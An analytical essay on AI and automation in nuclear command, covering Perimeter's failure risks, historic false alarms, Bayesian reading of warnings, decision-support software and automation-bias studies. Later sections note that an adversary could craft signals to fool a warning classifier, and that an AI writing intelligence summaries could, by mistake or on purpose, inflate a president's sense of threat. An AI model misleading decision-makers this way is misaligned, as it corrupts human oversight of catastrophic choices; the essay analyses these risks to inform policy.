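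The same calculation also weakens the argument, because the attack is no longer worthwhile once the chance of retaliation reaches 30%. A state that can already reach 50% through submarines, airborne commanders or pre-delegation has deterred this attacker, and raising the figure to 95% adds a safety margin without changing the attacker's decision. The assumed loss of 100 is also too low for a nuclear war. If the loss were 1,000, a 3% chance of retaliation would be enough. Automation makes sense only for a state whose leaders doubt that anyone would be left to retaliate, and the United States is a poor example.

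An enemy that believed it could disable an automated retaliation system would not be deterred by it, even if that belief was wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system, and many did. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that advantage launched a nuclear attack. Making retaliation depend on a single automated system is meant to make retaliation certain, but it would also make that system an attractive target.

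### What a false trigger would cost

A machine that retaliates automatically will launch if its sensors or software mistakenly detect an attack. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1% a year. The chance of at least one false launch in 40 years is then 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%. The table gives the result for other rates.

| Chance of a false launch in a year | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|
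| 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 33% |

If two rival states each had a system with a 0.1% yearly chance of a false launch, the chance of at least one false launch over 40 years would be nearly 8%. A false launch would probably lead to a full exchange, since the other side would retaliate against a real attack. If that war would be about as bad as one begun by a deliberate first strike, such a system is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate first strike by more than 0.1 percentage points. It cannot do so if that chance is already below 0.1%, as it may well be for the United States.

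Switching the machine on only in a crisis would reduce the risk substantially, and this is one of Perimeter's best features. If it were on for 1% of the time and the yearly rate stayed the same, the 4% would fall to about 0.04%. But the rate would be higher in a crisis, when false readings are most likely because conventional strikes might cut communications, operators would be tense, and a rival might test the system's defences.

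Nobody could know the system's true failure rate. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not failed in *n* years, one can be roughly 95% confident that its yearly failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate was under 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 years of operation without a failure. Engineers can instead estimate the reliability of each part and multiply, but that assumes the parts fail independently, an assumption that one explosion in the capital could violate. Podvig reports that Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but no test could have shown whether they succeeded.

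Using machine learning in place of fixed rules would make this worse. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that such systems are more opaque than rule-based ones like Perimeter and that there is hardly any data on nuclear war to train them on. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites the same lack of data as a reason to expect that states will not hand the launch decision to AI. It adds that an enemy could manipulate the system's inputs, and that researchers have found it very hard to make AI resist this. Both are good reasons not to build such a system, but a frightened government might build one anyway. The article also cites laws and agreements, but the American one it names, section 1638, is only a statement of policy.

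### A threat that a computer would carry out

Perimeter was meant for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state could also use automation for aggression, by invading a neighbour and announcing that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervenes. Nuclear threats in support of aggression are usually hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. The two political scientists tested whether automation would make them more convincing to British participants.

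Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, he has announced that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if they detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on. The participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked the troops, and said whether they would support such an attack.

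Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In the two public samples, they randomly assigned each person to one of the versions. The second sample read softer wording that did not say a computer would make the final decision. They could recruit only 117 Members of Parliament, so every MP read both versions of the softer text, in random order. The table compares the results for the automated threat with those for the threat Putin controlled.

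| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people think nuclear use was more likely? | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% for both versions |
| Were they less willing to cross Russia's line? | Yes | Slightly, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about nine points |
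| Did they expect more accidental use? | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No |

In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer controlled the weapons, compared with 10.9% when Putin did. More than 40% supported crossing it in both cases, so automation strengthened the threat but did not make it decisive. The earlier version of the study compared both explicit threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. After the vague warning, 35% of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Making the threat explicit seems to have mattered more than automating it.

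The MPs' answers are odd because automation made them less willing to act even though they did not think a nuclear strike was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and chose to avoid the worst case. MPs may also have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The result could also be due to chance. The MPs answered questions on three main outcomes, and if automation had no effect, at least one of three independent tests would still give a result this strong about 6% of the time.

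The design has other limits. Answering a survey doesn't involve the pressure, classified briefings or allied governments of a real crisis, and the sample is British. Participants were told that the automated system definitely existed and was on, which no government could be sure of. The imagined system would fire when NATO used aircraft or missiles, whereas Perimeter responds to nuclear explosions on Russian soil. The experiments are therefore better evidence about nuclear blackmail than about whether a Dead Hand would deter a first strike.

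Schwartz and Horowitz argue that claiming to have an automated system could be useful even if the other side only half believes it, and that a leader might deliberately keep the matter vague. A leader who bluffs gets some of the benefit without the risk of a false launch or the loss of personal control, which most leaders would hate. According to the RTVI news service's summary of his journal article, the political scientist Nathan Orlando thinks governments should keep AI out of launch decisions. He accepts that nobody can guarantee this, and that the suspicion of an automatic reply may make an attacker more cautious anyway.

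Bluffing about a Dead Hand also has risks. If rivals believe the bluff, they may copy it with a real system, or plan to disable the command network at the start of a war. If they doubt it, the bluffing state cannot easily prove its claim, because inspectors cannot see the software, just as they cannot when a state promises to keep humans in control. The state could stage a demonstration, but a convincing one might require building most of the machine, so bluffing can push a state towards having a real system.

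### Would Perimeter keep a promise of human control?

Russia has not promised to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control, but Perimeter is a good test of what such a promise would mean. If Podvig and Yarynich are right that leaders switch the system on and a crew gives the final order, the Lima statement would probably allow it, because people carry out both steps.

Britain's promise of "human political control" is harder to satisfy, because politicians only approve a rule before the attack and officers order the launch. A government could count switching the system on as political control, but by that standard a fully automatic machine would also qualify.

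The 2022 American policy also requires a person in the steps that inform and carry out a decision, and Perimeter falls short on both. The crew learns of an attack from sensors and a dead telephone line, with no analyst in between. After the crew acts, command rockets transmit the order to the silos, and if Blair's early account was right, many missiles fire without anyone turning a key. Perimeter may lack the check provided by the two-officer crew in each American launch centre.

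Whether the bunker crew makes up for this depends on what it can find out and what it is allowed to do. The crew is in a worse position than officers who receive an early warning, because it is called on to act only when the line to the leadership is dead and the obvious person to telephone cannot answer. The officers may have felt the ground shake, or they may be too deep underground to have felt anything. A crew trained to fire on the signal will be inclined to trust it, and all three officers read the same panel.

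The earlier numbers give a rough idea of the crew's effect. A machine with a 0.1% yearly chance of a false signal had a 4% chance of a false launch over 40 years. If the crew obeys every signal, the risk stays at 4%. If the crew can't tell true signals from false ones and refuses half of them, the risk falls to about 2%. An attacker would then face a 47.5% chance of retaliation instead of 95%, which is still well above the 30% needed to deter this attacker.

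A crew that could tell false signals from true ones would do much better. If it caught nine false signals in ten and obeyed every true one, the 40-year risk would drop to about 0.4% and deterrence would not suffer. The crew would need evidence from outside the system's sensors, such as ordinary radio broadcasts, contact with other military posts or the crew's own instruments. It would also need time and written permission to wait. Deterrence allows for a delay because retaliation after the warheads have landed has no half-hour deadline, although a crew in a damaged bunker cannot wait forever.

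Requiring a crew to fire the command rockets by hand also prevents faulty or hostile software from starting a launch by itself. The requirement protects less against software that feeds the sensors false readings and cuts the telephone line, because the crew would then see the conditions in which it expects to act.

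## Early warning and the judgement that an attack is under way

Perimeter's bunker crew would have acted on evidence that nuclear weapons had already exploded. A president who wants to retaliate before the warheads land must rely on a warning alone, and somebody must first judge within minutes whether the satellite and radar data show a real attack. Warning systems have raised false alarms many times, and machine learning could make the judgement better or worse.

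### How sensor data become a warning

After a series of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American warning process in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They explained that the satellites compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, so engineers have to make the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without showing operators too many irrelevant signals.

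Radars then look for the missile itself. They rely on different physics from infrared satellites, which helps guard against false alarms. The Moon can reflect a radar beam, for example, but it does not produce the infrared signal of a rocket engine. However, waiting for radars to confirm a launch takes several minutes.

In 1980 the duty officers at four command posts discussed anything doubtful in a telephone conference. If the threat seemed possible, they called a second type of conference, which brought in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could send aircraft into the air. A third type brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four cases led to the second type of conference and none to the third.

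NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, uses warning data to rate its confidence that an attack is under way. According to a declassified notification table in the National Security Archive, a rating of "medium" or "high" was enough to move the call straight to the conference that included the president.

Launch on warning means launching a counter-strike after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. If a state has ruled this out, it can respond to a warning by alerting people, protecting aircraft and waiting. Otherwise, it must judge whether the attack is real in limited time, because its land-based missiles may be destroyed before better evidence arrives.

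The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates's account of a false alarm on 9 November 1979, which he heard from his former colleague Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, telephoned him in the middle of the night to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He decided to wait for confirmation, but he was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to ring Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

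Blair believed that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when firing under attack became an established part of war planning and it mattered less to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Russia's published doctrine has also allowed for launch on warning since 2020. Podvig notes that it lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as grounds for nuclear use, and that a 2024 revision added a massive launch of other air and space weapons to those grounds.

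### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960 a radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack. The system gave this a certainty of 99.9%, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the UN General Assembly at the time, which was also a political reason to doubt the warning.

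The alarm that woke Brzezinski in 1979 came from a simulation. Journalists reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the same explanation. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion. It says that software simulating a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers had passed into the live display, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in response to the alarm, but the president was not on board.

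The false alarms of June 1980 are the best documented, and Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs them almost minute by minute. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

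At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Hart and Goldwater say that staff there rang NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained in a memo held in the National Security Archive that the command did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

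Everyone soon concluded that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer still called the second type of conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater thought the officer wanted to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig calls that explanation "way too generous", since NORAD had already said several times that it saw nothing. On 6 June the error came back while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews out again.

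On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled several American missile launches, five in most accounts. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. The crew under Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's picture did not confirm a launch, and Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Podvig, an official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

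On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar near the Arctic coast detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than earlier ones from that site. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his military chiefs during the incident. Podvig doubts this account because no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it. Some evidence also suggests that somebody demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later.

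### Did human judgement prevent a war?

Orlando, whose article RTVI summarised, argues that officers have repeatedly averted catastrophe by using their own judgement and departing from their instructions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* takes a similar view of Petrov. The table shows what people contributed in each case and what other obstacles to a launch existed.

| Alarm | What people did | Independent evidence | Other barriers to a launch |
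|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Staff recognised the Moon's echoes | No warning satellites existed yet | NORAD had not yet told the president |
| Simulated attack, 1979 | Officers checked with radar sites; Brzezinski waited | Radars and satellites showed no attack | Nobody had called the president |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Officers judged the data false, but also put bombers on alert | Direct sensor data showed no attack | Officers never called the conference that includes the president |
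| Petrov, 1983 | Petrov reported the alarm as false | The satellite picture showed no launch | Three higher command levels, and a Soviet practice of waiting for explosions |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably the same practice |

The popular account of Petrov exaggerates his part. Orlando writes that Petrov did nothing, although procedure required him to report the attack. But on Podvig's account, the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and Petrov passed on his assessment that it was wrong. His superiors would probably have recognised the error anyway. Even if they had not, Podvig thinks they would at most have sent the preliminary command, which only opens the channels for a launch order.

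Blair disagreed. He thought Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig has better evidence about the procedure, but he accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning. Nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done in the autumn of 1983, when relations with Washington were very tense. Petrov could not know either, so his decision was brave even if it did not prevent a nuclear war.

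People also caused some of these alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran training data while showing his equipment to a senior party official, and did not tell headquarters. The data showed a Chinese attack. The alarm reached the General Staff, and a command post cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

In the American cases of 1979 and 1980, officers did well because they had another source to compare with the screen. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons for the officers' confidence in June 1980: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. A more convincing false alarm might have shown every post the same plausible attack, leaving only the sensors to contradict it.

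People still disagree about how dangerous these alarms were. The two senators insisted that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war and that the human part of the system had worked. In 1985, however, GAO, Congress's audit agency, testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, because a premature reaction might mean bombers taking off, which would not itself start a war. But Soviet officers might have seen the bombers and raised their own alert.

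### What an alarm is worth

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive reports, pointed out that the same alarms could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this precise. It needs the chance of an attack before the alarm (the prior), the chance that the system would report a real attack, and the chance that it would report one when there is none:

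Chance of attack after an alarm = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, the system detects 99.9% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm one day in 10,000. In a million days there would be about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean only about a 1% chance of attack, even though the system is very accurate.

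Now suppose that during a serious crisis the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000. A million such days would bring 1,000 attacks and still only about 100 false alarms, so the same signal from the same sensors would mean about a 91% chance of attack.

A second sensor changes the result much more than most people would expect. In the table, the two sensors are assumed to have the same error rates and independent faults. All the figures are illustrative.

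| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | One alarm, second sensor sees nothing | Both sensors raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.001% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 1% | 99.999% |

Even in the crisis, if a second sensor detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 91% to about 1%. But this holds only once that sensor should have detected any missiles, and a state that plans to launch on warning may not want to wait that long.

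These results no longer hold if the sensors share a fault. If one false alarm in ten affected both sensors, perhaps because the same software processed their data, two alarms on a normal day would mean a 9% chance of attack instead of 99%.

No instrument measures the prior probability of an attack, so people supply it, often without noticing. Petrov doubted that the United States would attack out of the blue or with so few missiles, and he knew that the new satellites were unreliable. Podvig argues that the Americans' prior was built into their procedures. If planners assume that an attack could come at any minute, that assumption will shape both the checklists and the "sound judgement" that officers are supposed to use when the checklists do not cover the situation.

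Whoever sets the prior therefore has a large influence on the decision. If an intelligence summary made a president think, before any alarm, that an attack was a thousand times more likely, it could raise their estimate after an alarm from 1% to 91%, with no change to the warning system. An AI system that wrote the summary could cause this shift by mistake or on purpose.

### What machine learning could improve, and what it could make worse

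Machine learning could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than people can, which might give a president another minute or two. Agahi suggests that it could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles and look for unusual patterns that indicate a broken sensor. In the first example above, reducing false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that an alarm signals a real attack from 1% to 9%. Detecting 99.99% of attacks instead of 99.9% would barely change that chance, but would make retaliation slightly more certain.

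Simpler software that doesn't use machine learning can provide some of these benefits. After June 1980 NORAD added programs to check that each message matched the data behind it, and a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts. It also changed the format of its test messages so that they no longer included missile counts.

The most serious problem is the lack of real attacks to learn from, which would force developers to train a classifier on test flights and simulations. The false attack of 1979 was a simulation, and a classifier trained on similar ones might well have rated it as genuine.

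The training examples would also supply a prior. If developers used equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, a common way to teach a classifier a rare category, and did not correct for this, the classifier would treat an attack as having a 50% chance of happening that day. The alarm that meant a 1% chance of attack in the example would then appear as 99.99%. Somebody may have made a similar mistake with the 99.9% at Thule, by reading a measure of how closely the echoes matched an attack as the probability of one.

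Machine learning also tends to fail on inputs unlike those it has seen. The Moon in 1960, the lighting in 1983 and the big Norwegian rocket in 1995 were all unfamiliar, and a model could give any of them a confident but wrong label. People have trouble with unfamiliar events too, but they can look for other evidence, as officers did in 1979 when they rang the radar sites.

An enemy could exploit these weaknesses by designing signals that make the software report a false attack or miss a real one. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater worried about whether officers would recognise a real attack if they had first received false data. They were concerned about human confusion, but an enemy that obtained a copy of a classifier could study and test it in advance.

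Finally, officers may not be able to find out why the software reports high confidence. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the screen in 1980 had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment instead of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the software had produced the assessment. If NORAD based its own confidence rating on such an assessment, nobody could explain the rating that brings the president into the conference.

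### What is in use or planned

Public information about AI in American early warning is thin, and much of it comes from companies and commanders with reasons to sound ambitious:

- In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing the software described earlier, which is meant to reduce false missile tracks for the Space Force.
- In October 2024 the then head of Strategic Command said that advanced AI gave the United States "decision advantage" and strengthened deterrence, according to the Arms Control Association.
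- In March 2026 his successor made the remark quoted earlier about AI helping the command to interpret vast data streams.
- In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would bring together satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss, according to Agahi.

None of these statements shows that machine learning already judges whether an attack is under way. Strategic Command's "data streams" could include maintenance records as well as missile tracks. Agahi writes that the warning systems now use semi-automated technology and that human operators still interpret the results. But the September plan targets the stage where analysts combine evidence, and there the evidence from two independent sensors could come to depend on the same software.

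The pledges do little about any of this. People were in control during all five false alarms, so none of them would have violated the Lima statement. Having an officer read a screen, as officers did in June 1980, would probably satisfy even the broader 2022 commitment.

### A warning channel without machine learning

One remedy is to keep a second channel, without machine learning, between the sensors and the command posts. Simple, fixed-rule software that engineers can inspect would pass on satellite and radar data alongside any AI output. Officers could take precautions based on the AI output alone, but NORAD could not declare high confidence, and nobody could advise a launch, unless the second channel also showed an attack.

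The United States has done something like this before. After the false alarms of June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD switched after the second alarm to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software from the one that failed.

With the rates used above, requiring both channels to agree would mean missing about two genuine attacks in 1,000 instead of one. That increase is acceptable because a president can still retaliate after the warheads land. A more serious concern is that an enemy could jam or destroy the simpler channel. Officers would need to practise treating a dead channel as missing evidence, not as a report that all is well.

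Officers would also have to keep using the second channel. If the AI is right for years, they will be tempted to stop looking at anything else, as the crews at Minot stopped looking at the missiles. Podvig suggests that the checklists of 1980 needed an option for officers who did not trust the system and could not explain its behaviour. This option would be easy to add, and more useful with AI than it would have been with a faulty chip. But a second channel would not correct officers' prior belief about how likely an attack is, so a misleading intelligence summary could still make an accurate alarm look much worse than it is.

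### Giving up launch on warning

More time to decide would help with all of these errors, including a bad prior. The simplest way to get it is to stop planning to fire before the warheads land. The Soviet Union did without launch on warning for years, and Podvig says its leaders therefore never faced pressure to use their missiles before losing them. Some American campaigners want to take land-based missiles off high alert, so that nobody could launch them within minutes of a false alarm.

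The main objection is that deterrence would weaken, because Russia might hope to destroy all the American silo missiles if it knew they would stay in the ground during an attack. Defenders of the missiles add that the danger is theoretical. One wrote in Warrior Maven that in nearly 40 years of seminars he had met nobody who knew of a warning conference in which a president was asked to consider using a nuclear weapon. A state that had taken its missiles off alert could also appear to be preparing an attack if it put them back on alert in a crisis.

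The record of presidents is reassuring, but it is weak evidence. By the rule of thumb for rare events used earlier, 60 years without such a case shows only that such cases probably happen less than once in 20 years. The argument about losing the silos is also weaker than it sounds. A launch on warning makes sense only if the gain from firing at a real attacker, multiplied by the chance that the attack is real, exceeds the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, multiplied by the chance of a false alarm. At a 91% chance of attack, the gain would have to be at least a tenth as large as the harm. But the United States would still retaliate with its submarines, so the gain is only what the silo missiles would add to that retaliation.

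Defenders can reply that no president would launch on a warning from one sensor, and that requiring two would bring the chance of a mistake far below 9%. This is their best argument, but it depends on the two sensors being independent, and AI that merges their data could undermine that independence.

A state can give up launch on warning without a treaty, because most of the benefit is protection against its own false alarms, which it gains whatever its rivals do. A president could also do so without announcing it, and an attacker would still have to consider that the reply might be prompt. Podvig suspects that Russia may already do something similar, keeping launch on warning in its doctrine to create doubt while its forces rely mainly on retaliating later. If so, both governments could keep threatening to launch on warning without either having to do it.

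## AI that advises the people who decide

Even a president who had given up launch on warning would decide from a briefing, prepared by other people, on what has happened, what the options are and where each would probably lead. Decision-support software gathers information, forecasts outcomes or ranks options for a person who then decides. It does not launch weapons, so most of the promises and bills about human control allow it, but it can still strongly influence the decision.

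### How a list can settle a decision

Suppose an enemy has fired one small nuclear weapon at an American base overseas, and the president asks for options. Software produces the forecasts below, which are invented for this example.

| Option | Chance the enemy stops | Deaths if it stops | Deaths if it does not | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks, no strike | 30% | 5,000 | 500,000 | 351,500 |
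| Conventional strike | 40% | 20,000 | 500,000 | 308,000 |
| One nuclear strike | 55% | 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,305,000 |

The nuclear strike comes first if the screen sorts the options by the chance that the enemy stops, but last if it sorts them by expected deaths, with more than seven times as many as the conventional strike. Both lists use the same forecasts, and the president is free to choose from either. But a programmer may have picked the sorting rule years earlier without thinking about nuclear weapons.

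The forecasts have just as much influence. If the software put the nuclear strike's chance of success at 97%, that strike would also have the fewest expected deaths, about 247,000. Nobody could show that the 97% estimate was wrong, because no state has ever used a nuclear weapon against an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The software could also leave out options. If it showed only talks and a nuclear strike, a president who thought talks would look weak would be left with the strike. An on-screen countdown to the destruction of the silos has a similar effect. It makes waiting look like a loss, although the submarines would survive and the president could still retaliate the next day.

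### What the armed forces use

American commanders have said that AI matters to nuclear operations but have said little about what it does. According to the Arms Control Association, the head of Strategic Command who praised AI's "decision advantage" in October 2024 also mentioned the potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", which sounds like planning rather than early warning. In March 2026, his successor presented AI's role as part of a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. Neither commander described a tool that ranks strike options for a president.

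There are reasons to think no such tool is close. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They mentioned work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The department was mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work, and it had used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran.

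Conventional forces already rely on decision support. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets. In the war against Iran, Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Earlier, 20 people in an army corps had used it to match the work of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Officers who have worked this way for years will probably expect something similar when they move to nuclear planning.

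The Pentagon also buys general-purpose language models. OpenAI, Google and xAI had contracts to supply the military by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, had been the first major AI laboratory to agree to work on military networks, according to *Războiul dintre Pentagon și Anthropic a pornit de la scenariul unui atac* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which drew on The Washington Post.

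### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI was too unreliable to power autonomous weapons without endangering troops and civilians. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department wanted neither fully autonomous weapons nor mass domestic surveillance, but he objected to the company setting the limits. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, he said, according to Fortune (2026).

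A hypothetical missile attack became part of the argument. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, reportedly asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles on their way to the United States. Accounts of the exchange differ:

- Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* dates it to early December 2025 and says the missiles were hypersonic. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack.
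- The Washington Post's version, which Futurism and Antena 3 relayed, has an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January 2026. A defence official characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out".
- Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

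There is no public transcript, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Michael may have asked the question twice, or people may remember one conversation differently. If Amodei gave that answer, Michael had reason to be annoyed, because nobody wants to have to call a supplier during a missile attack. But if Anthropic had already agreed to missile defence, the two sides had solved the problem in the hypothetical.

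The question also concerned shooting missiles down, which is different from launching them. According to The Republic, Michael later traced the dispute to a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. He had come to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle. He also said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

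The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop its objections. Otherwise, it threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that would give the military more power over the company's products. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it. Around the time of the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon cut ties and applied the label. Anthropic sued, according to Newsmax. In July, a court released emails between Amodei and Michael showing that they were fighting over guardrails, not access (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic*). By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from the company (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses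 viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

As reported, neither of the disputed limits would have stopped an officer from asking Claude to summarise warning reports or rank nuclear strike options. GZH's *CEO da Anthropic "irrita" Pentágono e executivo da OpenAI busca acordo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in February that he was seeking a contract with similar exclusions. His examples were domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons, so that contract would also have allowed decision support. A supplier's terms are also a fragile safeguard, since the Pentagon replaced most of Anthropic's classified work in about half a year.

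### Do people catch bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to doubt. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment that looked for this bias among 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

According to Kahn and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment with cadets, participants saw an aircraft and had to use the shape of its wings and tail to say whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received sometimes incorrect advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

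In the 2023 results, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. Most presidents and their advisers presumably know a little.

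Kahn and colleagues ran their version in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9%, as a share of all those rounds, including ones in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

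This is encouraging, but the cadets also did better in the practice rounds. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart.

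Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which people were right from the start and the advice agreed with them. The public's total of 1,592 rounds is close to the number of easy rounds in which those 702 people got any AI advice (702 × 5 × 45% is about 1,580).

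People can die when operators reject good advice from a machine or trust bad advice. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew overruled the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because the automated identification failed and units habitually left the system on its automatic settings.

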